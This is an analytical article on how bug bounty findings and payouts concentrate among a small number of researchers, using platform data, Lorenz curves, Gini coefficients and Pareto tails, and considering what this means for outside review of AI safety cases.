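# Concentration of Bug Bounty Findings and Earnings Among a Few Researchers, and What It Implies for AI Safety Review

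## How bug bounties work and how concentration is measured

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in its systems. The term dates from 1995, when the browser company Netscape opened such a program with a $50,000 budget. Google followed in 2010 and Facebook in 2011, according to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022). The outsiders, usually called researchers, bug hunters or white hats, work without a contract and choose their own targets and hours.

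Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, based on earlier studies, that only a small fraction of hunters find a substantial amount of bugs, even though the talent pool looks large. This claim is plausible but imprecise. The fraction could be of everyone who ever opened an account or only of those who found something, and a "substantial amount" could refer to reports, serious flaws or dollars.

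The answers also matter for reviewing AI safety cases. A safety case is a developer's structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use, and it needs outside critics to look for flaws. Bounty programs record which outsiders find flaws, so their records may indicate how few people a review of safety cases would end up relying on. AI developers already use bounties. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all launched new bounty programs in recent years.

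### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher notices that she can open another customer's invoice by changing one digit in a web address. She writes down the steps, explains the harm and files a report through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for many organisations. The report starts as "New". If the affected organisation pays for HackerOne's checking service, HackerOne's staff validate the report before passing it to the organisation's own team. Once that team accepts the flaw as real, the report becomes "Triaged" and engineers start on a fix. After the fix, the researcher may test again, and the report closes as "Resolved".

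HackerOne's *Report States* also defines less favorable outcomes. "Informative" means that the information is true but calls for no action. "Not Applicable" means that the report contains no valid issue that anyone can reproduce. "Spam" covers reports that describe no legitimate flaw at all. A researcher's reputation score on the platform rises 7 points for a resolved report, falls 5 for one that is not applicable, falls 10 for spam, and doesn't change for an informative one. For the purpose of counting, a valid report is one that the program accepts as describing a real flaw within its rules. The labels don't always mean the same thing on different platforms. Bugcrowd is HackerOne's main rival, and its *Assigning Submission Statuses* explains that "Triaged" means only that a Bugcrowd engineer has confirmed the report as valid and unique, and the customer has yet to accept it.

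A duplicate, meaning a report of a flaw that someone else reported first, usually earns no money. Under Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards*, only the first person to report a flaw can receive cash, and only if the customer had not already entered it as a known issue. On HackerOne, a customer may close several reports as duplicates of one another because a single fix resolves them all. Two equally skilled researchers can therefore find the same flaw a day apart, and the record of paid findings will show only one of them. Bugcrowd does give the second finder points, awarding 10 for a critical flaw compared with 40 for the first finder.

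Bugcrowd grades the severity of flaws from P1 (critical) to P5 (no practical way to exploit them), and the first reporter earns 40, 20, 10, 5 or 0 points depending on the grade. The customer sets the cash amount, with the platform's advice, and pays more for higher grades. Programs assess severity differently. GitLab, a software company whose *HackerOne Process* is public, calculates a score under CVSS, a common industry scale. GitHub uses its own guidelines, and at least two of its security engineers must agree on both the severity and the amount, according to GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?*

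GitLab's program sits on a platform, while Google's is company-run, so Google receives, checks and pays for reports itself. It publishes tables of maximum rewards, and its reviewers adjust each payment for factors such as the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. In 2023 it paid 632 researchers from 68 countries. The number of findings differs from the number of reports because a single report can lead to several bugs in different products, most reports lead to none, and Google's staff merge bugs that share an underlying cause. After that merging, Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers in the main Google program over 2023 and 2024, an average of just under two each. Counting raw reports would have given a different average and quite possibly a different ranking.

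Programs also differ in who may take part. Private programs admit only invited researchers and keep reports confidential, while public programs are open to anyone on the platform. Every program on HackerOne starts private, and the company's *Private vs. Public Programs* advises customers to invite more than 100 researchers and handle at least ten reports before going public, because the volume of reports can then increase five- to tenfold. The software company Atlassian has a similar rule for outside developers who make apps for its products. According to *Bug bounty going public*, any bounty program these developers launch after 1 February 2026 starts private and then moves to public, which can take up to six months.

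Private programs make concentration hard to measure from outside. Wachs collected all 124,172 reports publicly listed on HackerOne from January 2014 to November 2021, which were credited to 14,371 researchers and addressed to 502 organisations. They cover only around a fifth of the vulnerabilities that the platform handled. The rest are unlikely to be a random sample, since HackerOne's *Invitations* lists an established reputation among the conditions for an invitation to a private program. If researchers with strong records do much of their work in private programs, public data will understate their share.

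### Top share, Lorenz curve and Gini coefficient

In a hypothetical example, ten researchers each have at least one valid report. Their counts are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 25, for a total of 50.

The top share is the fraction of all findings or earnings that belongs to a stated top fraction of researchers. Here the top 10% is one person, who has 25 of the 50 reports, or 50%. The top 20% have 34 reports, or 68%, and the bottom five researchers have six, or 12%. So an elite finds "most" of the flaws in this group if the cut-off is 20%, but not if it is 10%, since exactly half isn't most.

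The Lorenz curve shows every cut-off at once. CORE Econ's *Measuring inequality* describes the version economists use for income. The horizontal axis lines up the population from poorest to richest, and the height of the curve gives the fraction of total income received by everyone up to that point. For the ten researchers, the curve passes through 12% at the halfway mark, 32% at the 80% mark and 50% at the 90% mark, then rises steeply to 100%. If everyone had five reports, the curve would be a straight diagonal, called the line of equality.

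The Gini coefficient summarizes the curve in one number. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* defines it as A divided by A + B, where A is the area between the diagonal and the curve and B is the area under the curve. It is 0 when all researchers have the same count, and it approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. For the ten researchers, A is 0.298 and B is 0.202, so the coefficient is about 0.60.

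A second definition gives nearly the same answer in large groups but a noticeably different one in small groups. CORE Econ's *Unemployment, wages, and inequality* takes the average difference between every pair of people, divides it by the mean and halves the result. The average difference between two of the ten researchers is about 6.6 reports and the mean is 5, which gives 0.66 instead of 0.60. To interpret the figure for a program with a dozen active researchers, one has to know which definition the analyst used.

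The Gini coefficient can hide how much of the total the top researcher holds. In one hypothetical group of ten, one person has half the reports and the other nine split the rest equally. In another, five people have nine reports each and five have one each. Both groups have a Gini coefficient of 0.40 by the area method, but the top researcher's share is 50% in the first and 18% in the second. The top share is therefore a more direct measure for questions about elites.

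### The denominator

Now suppose that the program has ninety other people besides the ten researchers with valid reports. Ten of them submitted reports, all of which the program rejected, and the other eighty opened an account but never submitted anything. The fifty valid reports are unchanged.

The same data give three correct figures for the share of valid reports held by the top 10%, depending on who is counted. Among the hundred registered accounts, the top 10% are ten people, who hold 100% of the valid reports. Among the twenty people who submitted something, the top 10% are two people, who hold 68%. Among the ten with a valid report, the top 10% is one person, who holds 50%. The Gini coefficient also falls as the group narrows, from 0.96 to 0.80 to 0.60.

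On real platforms the gap between the denominators is much wider. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) counted over one million registered hackers and said that much of this community was "still exploring and learning". Wachs could trace public reports to 14,371 people, at most 1.4% of that number, though his count leaves out people whose only reports were private. The top 1% of a million accounts would be 10,000 people, equal to about 70% of the number with a public credit, while the top 1% of credited researchers would be about 144 people.

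The number of accounts also changes for reasons unrelated to finding flaws. HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020) gave the size of the community as 600,000. A fixed group of 6,000 people was therefore the top 1% in that report and at most the top 0.6% in the next one, regardless of what its members did in between.

Counting only people with a valid report gives the most stable denominator. It is also the strictest test of the claim that an elite dominates, because it measures inequality among those who succeeded and leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Counting all submitters includes some of the people who failed, along with people who submitted spam. People who searched for weeks and found nothing to submit appear only among the registered accounts, where they can't be distinguished from people who signed up and did nothing more.

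### The tail exponent

Top shares and Gini coefficients describe a group as it stands. The tail exponent, written g here, describes how fast very productive researchers become rare as the bar goes up. It belongs to a family of distributions named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which the fraction of researchers with more than x reports is

(m/x)^g

where m is the smallest count at which the rule holds. With g = 2, doubling the bar leaves a quarter of the people above it. With g = 1.16 it leaves about 45%. A lower exponent therefore means a fatter tail and stronger concentration.

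The top share follows in two steps. Let p be the fraction of researchers above the bar x, so that p = (m/x)^g. In a Pareto distribution with g above 1, the average count of the people above any bar is a fixed multiple of that bar, so the people above x average x/m times as many reports as the population as a whole. Their share of the total is then p times x/m. Since x/m equals p^(-1/g), the top fraction p holds

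p^(1-1/g)

of the total. The Gini coefficient of the same distribution, from the area under its Lorenz curve, is 1/(2g-1). Some values:

| Tail exponent g | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of top 20% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 45% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 34% | 0.20 |

The top row is the 80/20 rule, which holds exactly when g is ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16 (*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics*, 2013). Some papers quote an exponent that is larger by one, because they describe the density of the distribution instead of the fraction above a bar. For example, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives 2.1 for American wealth, which corresponds to g = 1.1 and means that the richest 20% hold about 86%. Using 2.1 as g in the formula above would make that share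 much too small.

The formula fails when g is 1 or lower, because the theoretical mean is then infinite and the share of even the top 1% approaches the whole as the sample grows. When g is above 1, the fit can still be a problem. Pareto's rule often holds only in the tail, so p refers to people above m, and people with one or two reports may follow some other pattern. Dormant accounts don't affect the exponent, since they never reach the tail. The rule may also break down at the very top, where people are limited by the hours they can work. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* also warns that other lopsided distributions, such as the log-normal, can look similar. Where actual counts exist, adding them up is safer than inferring a top share from a fitted exponent.

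### What to count, and where

Three hypothetical researchers show how much the choice of unit can matter. Ana files twenty low-severity reports at $150 each, Ben files four critical ones at $3,000 each, and Chen files six high-severity ones to a generous program that pays $2,500 each. The point values are Bugcrowd's.

| Researcher | Valid reports | Severity points | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 100 | $3,000 |
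| Ben | 4 | 160 | $12,000 |
| Chen | 6 | 120 | $15,000 |

Ana has the most findings, Ben the most severity points, and Chen the highest earnings. Ana has two-thirds of the reports but a tenth of the earnings. Severity points are a convention. Bugcrowd counts one critical flaw as worth eight low ones, and a company with a customer database might well set a higher ratio.

Among the publicly listed HackerOne reports with a visible payment, Wachs found a mean payment of $1,047 and a median of $300, so a minority of large rewards raises the average far above the typical payment. Only 19% of the listed reports showed a payment, so any estimate of earnings from public pages is based on that fraction.

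The platforms' leaderboards also don't show who finds the most. HackerOne ranks researchers over a 90-day period by multiplying their reputation by two percentile scores, Signal and Impact. HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines Signal as average reputation per report and Impact as average reputation per bounty. A researcher who files many valid but minor reports can therefore rank below one who files a few severe ones.

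The last choice is whether to measure concentration within one program or across the whole platform. A researcher who filed 30 of a program's 60 valid reports, and none elsewhere, accounts for half of that program's valid reports but only 0.5% of the platform's if the platform has 6,000. Conversely, someone who files two valid reports to each of a hundred programs may have the most on the platform without leading any single program. Intigriti's *Leaderboard, reputation and streak* describes separate rankings for each program and for the platform as a whole, which may list different researchers.

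How much concentration within a program differs from concentration across the platform depends on whether researchers spread their work across many programs or stay with a few. Wachs divided each researcher's reports in a year by the number of organisations that received them. Among researchers with at least two reports in the year, the average was between two and three in the early years and nearly four by 2020 and 2021, so researchers had come to work more often for the same organisations. A researcher who works this way can account for much of one program's findings but very little of the platform's. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) fitted a tail exponent of 1.63 to public HackerOne data. That exponent describes findings per researcher within a single program, so putting it into the Pareto formula would not give the top researchers'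 share across the platform.

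## How much the top researchers find and earn

*Fixing a Hole*, a chapter by Ryan Ellis, Keman Huang, Michael Siegel, Katie Moussouris and James Houghton in *New Solutions for Cybersecurity*, counts paid findings per researcher on a platform and in a company-run program. The platform data cover 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months, including those of Twitter, Square, Slack and Coinbase. The company data cover 45 months of Facebook's program, and Facebook funded the research. The security firm Trail of Bits reports the main numbers in a blog post, *On Bounties and Boffins*, which uses them to argue that companies should hire consultants instead of running bounties. Trail of Bits does such consulting, but the counts don't depend on its argument.

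Across the two data sets, 7% of the researchers with at least one paid bug had ten or more. They received 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total, and the other 93% received 2,523.

The same counts imply that the group of top researchers needed to account for most of the paid bugs was somewhere between about 11% and 24% of all researchers. The top 1% was six people on HackerOne and seven at Facebook, so there must have been about 1,300 researchers in total, and about 91 in the top 7%. A majority of the 4,145 bounties is 2,073, which is 451 more than those 91 people had. Nobody below them had more than nine, so reaching a majority takes at least 51 more people, which brings the group to about 11% of all researchers. If the remaining 93% all had the same number of bounties, it would take about 18% of them to reach a majority, which would bring the group to about 24% of all researchers.

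The top few researchers had a smaller share of bounties than the 80/20 rule suggests. The top six on HackerOne had 161 bounties, about 27 each, and the top seven at Facebook had 274, about 39 each. Together, these 13 people had about 10% of all bounties. In a pure Pareto distribution where the top 7% hold 39%, the tail exponent is about 1.5 and the top 1% hold about 20%, nearly twice as much. Part of this gap arises because the two groups were ranked separately, and the eighth person at Facebook may have had more bounties than the sixth on HackerOne. That probably doesn't explain all of it.

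The top six researchers on HackerOne earned an average of $16,544 a year from 1.17 bugs a month, according to Trail of Bits. The top seven at Facebook earned $34,255 a year from 0.87 bugs a month. That is roughly $1,200 per bug on HackerOne and $3,300 at Facebook.

Trail of Bits remarked that $34,255 is slightly less than a pest control worker makes in Mississippi. The comparison is a bit unfair, since finding ten bugs a year may not be full-time work, and Trail of Bits thought the researchers were probably security professionals with a side business. Earnings also vary widely around the averages. One Facebook participant earned $183,000 in 21 months, or about $104,000 a year, and Google once paid $60,000 for a single submission to its Chromium program.

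Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, objected that the study used only a "fragment" of the platform's data. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*, he agreed that the community follows a power law. He said top performers were orders of magnitude ahead of newcomers, but that many newcomers rise quickly.

Mickos is right that 61 programs may not represent the platform, but the sampling probably makes the measured concentration too low. The top 1% submitted bugs to nearly five different programs on average, so a sample of programs includes only part of their work, but it includes all the work of a researcher who stayed with one sampled program. HackerOne usernames also couldn't be matched to Facebook's data, so anyone active in both appears as two less productive people. However, Trail of Bits suspected that some of the top accounts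 belonged to teams. If so, the leading individuals found fewer bugs than the counts show, which would make the measured concentration too high.

### Top earners on the platforms

In 2016 Bugcrowd described a new tier of "super hunters", ten researchers who had collected 23% of everything the platform had paid. CIO Insight's *Super Bug Hunters Collect Millions in Bounties* (2016) also reports that Bugcrowd paid $2,054,721 for 6,724 submissions between January 2013 and March 2016. The ten therefore earned about $473,000 in total, an average of about $47,000 each, or $14,500 a year over the 39 months.

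Bugcrowd had 26,782 researchers by then, so the ten were 0.04% of its accounts. They were a larger fraction of the researchers who had been paid, but that fraction depends on how many people shared the 6,724 payments. At most 6,724 people could have been paid, so about three-quarters of the accounts or more had earned no cash. The top 1% of paid researchers could have earned a share close to 23% if only a thousand people had been paid, or well above 23% if thousands had.

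Around 2018, CRN's *The Bug Bounty Business* reported that roughly 12% of researchers on HackerOne made $20,000 or more a year from bounties, and put the community at more than 160,000 people. The 12% must describe a far smaller group, most likely people who answered a survey, because 12% of the whole community would be at least 19,200 people earning a total of at least $384 million a year. HackerOne had paid only some $24 million in the six years since its launch. HackerOne also found that the top hunters in India earned 16 times the median salary of a software engineer there, compared with 2.4 times in the United States, but these figures likewise depend on who counts as a top hunter.

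Counts of researchers who have earned more than a fixed sum are easier to interpret. HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* (2019) reports that over 50 people had earned more than $100,000 in the past year and six had earned more than $1 million since joining. The number above $1 million rose from 12 in 2021 to 22 in 2022, when the platform had paid $230 million in total, according to SoS-VO's *HackerOne Surpasses $230 Million in Paid Bug Bounties*. By October 2023, 30 people had passed $1 million, one of them had passed $4 million, and the platform had paid more than $300 million in total (HackerOne, 2023).

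These numbers set a minimum for the top earners' share of all HackerOne payouts. Twenty-nine people had earned over $1 million each and one had earned over $4 million, for a total of more than $33 million. These thirty people had therefore received at least about 11% of everything HackerOne had ever paid. The true share was higher, since many of them had presumably earned well above $1 million.

### The top 100 on HackerOne

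HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) states that bounty programs on the platform paid $81 million from July 2024 to June 2025. It puts the earnings of the top ten researchers at $7.6 million and those of the top 100 at $31.8 million. Dividing $31.8 million by $81 million gives the top 100's share of payouts only if both sums cover the same year, and HackerOne's wording is unclear on this. The $31.8 million figure appears in a review of the past year, but the accompanying text attributes it to the "Top 100 all-time earners".

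That sum and the $7.6 million for the top ten are both consistent with a single year's earnings. The highest earner made $1,079,738 in the twelve months, and the top ten averaged $760,000. Neither sum can be a lifetime total, because lifetime earnings never go down. By October 2023, thirty people had already earned more than $33 million between them, and the ten highest lifetime earners had earned at least $13 million.

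The $31.8 million can still be read in two ways. It may be what the year's 100 highest earners made, in which case they received 39% of the payouts. Or it may be what the 100 highest lifetime earners made that year. Some of them may have slowed down or stopped, so the year's actual top 100 earned at least as much, and 39% is a minimum if the $31.8 million is all bounties. The $81 million consists of bounties, but researchers can also earn money on HackerOne from penetration tests (security tests that a customer orders in advance) and code reviews. If their totals include that income, 39% could be somewhat too high under either reading.

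The 39% happens to match the share of the top 7% in *Fixing a Hole*, but neither figure confirms the other. *Fixing a Hole* counted bounties, whereas HackerOne added up dollars, and a hundred people are probably far less than 7% of the researchers HackerOne paid.

The fraction of paid researchers who make up the top 100 is uncertain. HackerOne gives a mean of $39,500 per researcher and a median of $13,800. If the mean covered everyone paid that year, about 2,050 people would have shared the $81 million, and the top 100 would be the top 5%. But the average bounty was $1,090, which implies around 74,000 payments, or 36 per person. That is hard to believe when 93% of the researchers in *Fixing a Hole* had about two paid bugs each over periods of two to four years. The mean probably leaves out many occasional finders, in which case more than 2,050 researchers were paid and the top 100 were less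 than 5% of them.

HackerOne's ten leaders received about 9% of its payouts, while Bugcrowd's ten super hunters received 23%. This doesn't show that HackerOne was less concentrated, because ten people are a smaller fraction of a larger group, so their share falls as a platform grows even if the shape of the distribution stays the same. HackerOne's leaders earned far more per person, about $760,000 in one year compared with $14,500 for Bugcrowd's.

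Relatively few programs pay most of the bounties. HackerOne had over 1,950 customer programs, according to its 2025 report. The ten largest payers spent $21.6 million, or 27% of the total, and the top 100 spent $51.4 million, or 63%. The top 100 researchers received about 39% of the total. A leading researcher's income may therefore depend on the budgets of relatively few companies.

A "researcher" on these leaderboards is not always one person. HackerOne's leaderboard now includes collectives as well as individuals, and some reports come from AI agents that search for flaws by themselves. Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million!* (2025) puts the number of valid reports from such agents at more than 560. HackerOne received 84,900 valid reports that year, so the agents' share was under 1% and can hardly have affected the ranking of the top 100 as a whole. That share excludes reports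 from people who used AI tools and filed under their own names, because those count as human reports.

Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform run by the security company Positive Technologies, paid more than 160 million rubles in 2025. According to CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026), 43 researchers earned more than 1 million rubles each, and six of those earned more than 5 million. Together, the 43 therefore earned at least 67 million rubles, about 42% of 160 million. The largest single reward was just under 5 million rubles, so each of the top six was paid for more than one report.

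The 42% depends on the total paid, and the platform's figures are slightly inconsistent. It accepted 2,909 reports for payment at an average of over 65,000 rubles, which implies a total of about 189 million rubles. With that total, the minimum share for the 43 falls to 35%. With either total, a group equal to 0.13% of the 32,000 registered researchers received more than a third of the money. The 43 were at least 1.5% of the people who got paid, because 2,909 accepted reports can't have come from more than 2,909 people.

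### Company-run programs

Google and Microsoft publish how much they pay and how many people they pay, which gives an average but not the share that went to the top earners. In 2023, Google paid 632 researchers $10 million, an average of about $15,800 (Google, 2024). In 2025, it paid over 700 researchers more than $17 million, or about $24,000 each, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record $20 million, or about $35,600 each, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, August 2026).

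| Company and period | Total paid | People paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | $10 million | 632 | $15,800 |
| Google, 2025 | over $17 million | over 700 | about $24,000 |
| Microsoft, reported in August 2026 | $20 million | 562 | $35,600 |

Google's total bug bounty payouts rose by about 70% between 2023 and 2025, but the number of people it paid rose by only about 10%, so average earnings per researcher rose by about half. The average would have risen by the same amount whether everyone's earnings grew by half or a few dozen people received the entire increase.

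An average is also a poor guide to what the typical researcher earns. On HackerOne the mean was nearly three times the median. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio at Microsoft, whose program has different products, prices and participants. If the ratio did hold, half of Microsoft's 562 researchers would have earned less than about $12,400.

Google does publish something about its events, which gives a hint of concentration. In 2025 it held four editions of bugSWAT, an invitation-only gathering where researchers look for flaws in selected products:

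| Event | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | over 70 | over $400,000 |
| Sunnyvale | 130 | $1,600,000 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 |
| Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 |

The rewards add up to about $2.9 million, or 17% of what Google paid that year. The invited researchers filed about 384 reports and must have numbered fewer than that, and some probably attended more than one event. They also had access that other researchers lacked, so part of their lead in earnings came from being invited.

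The yearly earnings in *Fixing a Hole* imply that the top seven researchers in Facebook's program collected about $900,000 over the 45 months. The seven are ranked by paid bugs, so others may have earned more.

### Open-source software

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) and most of the large studies that followed covered only bounty programs, so they can't show whether findings concentrate in the same way where nobody pays for them. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues) covered everyone credited with flaws in four large open-source projects, whether or not they had received a bounty. The projects were the Linux kernel, the PHP programming language, the Apache web server and the Mozilla suite, which includes the Firefox browser.

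They began with CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These entries don't name the person who reported the flaw, so they searched security advisories, bug trackers and other public records for the names, then merged different spellings and email addresses that belonged to the same person. By January 2021 they had identified at least one reporter for 4,756 of the 5,648 CVEs, or 84%. Of the 2,193 reporters, 2,060 were individuals and the rest were organisations or teams.

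About 20% of the reporters accounted for around 80% of the reports. For each project, Alexopoulos and colleagues found the point where the top reporters' share of all reporters and their share of the reports add up to 100%. If the top 22% of reporters have 78% of the reports, for example, the score is 78/22. Every distribution has such a point. A perfectly equal group would score 50/50, and a higher first number means more concentration. The ten hypothetical researchers with counts from 1 to 25 in the previous section would score 74/26.

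| Project | Top reporters | Their share of reports | CVEs linked to a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 22% | 78% | 27–55% |
| Linux kernel | 28% | 72% | 0–2% |
| PHP | 30% | 70% | 22–33% |
| Apache | 41% | 59% | 6% |

The last column gives a range because payment records are incomplete. The low figure counts confirmed bounties, and the high figure counts every flaw reported by anyone who received at least one bounty.

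At most 2% of Linux's CVEs had a link to a bounty, yet its reports were slightly more concentrated than those of PHP, where bounties were much more common. So a small group can dominate reporting with almost no prize money. Mozilla had the most bounties and the most concentrated reports, but four projects are too few to separate the effect of bounties from other differences between them. For instance, about a third of Mozilla's CVEs came from people inside the organisation, compared with less than a tenth in each of the other projects.

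Apache had no reporter with more than 20 reports, PHP had four, Linux had 18 and Mozilla had 49. Top reporters also stayed longer with some projects than with others. The median time between first and latest report was more than eight years for Mozilla's ten most productive reporters and three years for Linux's. In any given year, roughly half of the people who reported a flaw in Mozilla or Linux were doing so for the first time.

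Only 83 of the 2,193 reporters had reported flaws in two or more of the four projects, and just one, iDefense, had reported flaws in all four. iDefense was a bounty program and probably passed on the work of several people. Counting it and other organisations as single reporters makes the top individual researchers look more productive than they were. Alexopoulos and colleagues also assumed that whoever reported a flaw had discovered it, which they acknowledged may not always be true.

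Some of the payments came through the Internet Bug Bounty, a program that HackerOne hosts for selected open-source projects. When Ellis and Bollampalli collected all of its public reports for *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, it covered 21 projects, including curl, Ruby, Rust and Django. In older data, Alexopoulos and colleagues found HackerOne bounty records for 161 CVEs, of which 142 concerned PHP, 15 Apache and 4 Linux. PHP thus had 88% of these records, although Linux had four times as many CVEs in total. A PHP specialist could therefore rank high in this program, while an equally productive Linux specialist might not appear at all.

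The Internet Bug Bounty is also a good example of how earnings can become more concentrated while findings stay the same. In May 2026, CNews' *Работайте бесплатно* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Register, listed steep cuts in the program's rewards:

| Severity | Earlier reward | Reduced reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 |
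| Low | $597 | $68 |

HackerOne said the rewards adjust automatically to what the sponsors contribute. Rewards at all four severity levels fell by at least three-quarters, but the lowest fell the most. A critical flaw used to pay about 15 times as much as a low one and now pays about 33 times as much. Suppose one researcher finds a single critical flaw and another finds ten low ones. The first would have received 61% of their combined earnings under the earlier rewards and would receive 77% under the reduced ones.

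### The top 1% against the bottom 90%

The best available count of paid researchers, in *Fixing a Hole*, does not support the claim on some advice sites for aspiring bug hunters that the top 1% earn more than the bottom 90% combined. The top 1% had about 10% of the bounties, while the bottom 93% had 61%. Excluding the most productive people in that 93%, the bottom 90% still had at least 2,170 bounties, compared with 435 for the top 1%. The top 1% would have needed about five times as much per bounty to earn more. According to Trail of Bits, they did tend to report the more valuable bugs, but payment records would be needed to show a gap that large.

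The claim can be trivially true if it counts every registered account. On Standoff, at most 2,909 of 32,000 registered researchers (about 9%) earned anything in 2025. The bottom 90% therefore earned nothing, so anyone with a single paid report earned more than they did. For someone deciding whether to take up bug hunting, this comparison shows only that most people who register don't get paid.

The table below lists the top researchers' shares and the population each share was calculated from. Some are shares of reports and others are shares of money, and they cover either whole careers or single years, so the last column isn't a ranking of platforms.

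| Source | Period | Population counted | Top fraction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing a Hole*, via Trail of Bits | 23 months (HackerOne), 45 months (Facebook) | About 1,300 researchers with a paid bug | Top 1% of each data set | 10% of bounties |
| *Fixing a Hole*, via Trail of Bits | As above | As above | Top 7% | 39% of bounties |
| Bugcrowd, via CIO Insight | January 2013 to March 2016 | 26,782 registered researchers | Top 10 people (0.04%) | 23% of payouts |
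| HackerOne | Launch to October 2023 | Everyone ever paid, number unknown | 30 people with over $1 million | At least about 11% of payouts |
| HackerOne | July 2024 to June 2025 | Everyone paid that year, probably more than 2,050 people | Top 10 people | About 9% of payouts |
| HackerOne | July 2024 to June 2025 | As above | Top 100 people (probably under 5%) | About 39% of payouts |
| Standoff, via CNews | 2025 | 32,000 registered, at most 2,909 paid | 43 people (0.13% of registered) | At least 35–42% of payouts |
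| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Up to January 2021 | 2,193 reporters of flaws in four open-source projects | Top 20% | About 80% of reports |

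## Why a few researchers come out ahead

### Skill and hours

Akgul and colleagues surveyed 159 bug bounty hunters and interviewed 24. Most of the 159 probably came from a list of people with a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who tried and found nothing. Just over half spent less than ten hours a week on bug bounties, and about a tenth spent 30 hours or more. Of the 115 who reported their yearly bounty income, 33 earned less than $1,000 and 12 earned at least $75,000.

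Hours alone can hardly explain that spread. Someone who works 40 hours a week works eight times as long as someone who works five, but the 12 high earners made at least 75 times as much as anyone in the bottom group. The published table lists hours and income separately, so it doesn't show whether the high earners worked the longest. Even if they did, they could have worked more because they were already earning well. Five interviewees said uncertain income kept them from hunting full time.

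The evidence on skill is less direct. Akgul and colleagues asked how serious each of 16 challenges was and estimated a weight w for each. In their model, the probability that a researcher rates challenge j above challenge k is

w_j/(w_j + w_k)

Lacking the right expertise for a target has a weight of 0.068 and lacking time has a weight of 0.043, so a researcher would rate missing expertise as the bigger problem about 61% of the time. This is modest evidence that lack of skill holds researchers back more than lack of time. The two highest weights are for problems that arise after a finding, namely slow or missing responses from programs (0.130) and disappointing responses, such as a lower reward than expected (0.120).

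Respondents ranked learning as the second-greatest benefit of bug hunting, after money, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from reports that programs had made public. Public reports should narrow differences in skill, but four interviewees noted that readers can find the same flaw elsewhere, and one said that everyone then tries to "score the same issue on different programs". A researcher who learns a method from a public report may therefore be racing everyone else who read it.

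### The race to report first

Suppose eleven researchers are looking for the same flaw, and in any short stretch of time one of them is four times as likely to find it as each of the others. If she searches at a rate of 4 and the other ten at a rate of 1 each, the rates add up to 14. She is therefore first to find the flaw 4/14 of the time, or 29%, and each of the others is first 1/14 of the time, or 7%. For a flaw that only she can find, she is first 100% of the time.

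On flaws that everyone can find, the first-reporter rule makes rewards proportional to speed, so someone who is four times as fast collects four times as many. If the program instead paid all eleven researchers for a flaw, and left it open until each had found it, they would all earn the same regardless of speed.

The gap grows when some flaws are beyond most researchers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws of equal value. All eleven researchers can find 80 of them, but only the fast one, who works four times as fast as each of the others, can find the other 20. She will collect about 23 of the 80 and all of the 20, or 43 in total, while each of the others will collect about 5.7. She will therefore earn 7.5 times as much as each of them.

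The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern fits what researchers told Akgul and colleagues. Three interviewees said duplicate reports are mainly a problem for people who look for easy flaws. Respondents also ranked duplicates among the top five challenges.

Reporting a flaw first affects a researcher's reputation as well as their income. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a duplicate report earns at most 2 points, compared with 7 for a valid one. It earns nothing if the program had already fixed the flaw, and it loses the researcher 5 points if the original report was already public. The size of the bounty matters even more, since one far above the program's average adds 50 points and one far below it adds 10. A researcher who finds rare, severe flaws therefore builds a reputation much faster than one who finds common ones.

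### Reputation and private programs

Reputation can turn early success into later success, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. This happens most clearly through private programs. In the public race above, the researcher who searches at a rate of 1 is first 7% of the time. In a private program with four equally fast rivals, she would be first 20% of the time with the same skill.

This advantage depends on who else is invited. If her four rivals all search at a rate of 4, her share falls to 6%, slightly less than in the public race. Among Akgul and colleagues' interviewees, 11 preferred private programs and 9 preferred public ones. Nine said private programs had fewer researchers, but three said they were just as crowded.

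An older post, HackerOne's *Fair and Transparent Hacker Invitations*, describes how the platform once chose whom to invite. It ranked researchers by percentile on reputation (R), accuracy (S, for Signal) and severity (I, for Impact), then calculated a score:

(6R + 3S + I)/10

A veteran at the 90th percentile for reputation, accuracy and severity gets a score of 90. A newcomer with the same accuracy and severity, but at the 20th percentile for reputation, gets 48. High scorers received most of the early invitations, and lower scorers had a better chance as a program matured. HackerOne wrote that a newer researcher with an equal Signal could receive as many invitations as a veteran, but these weights would make that difficult.

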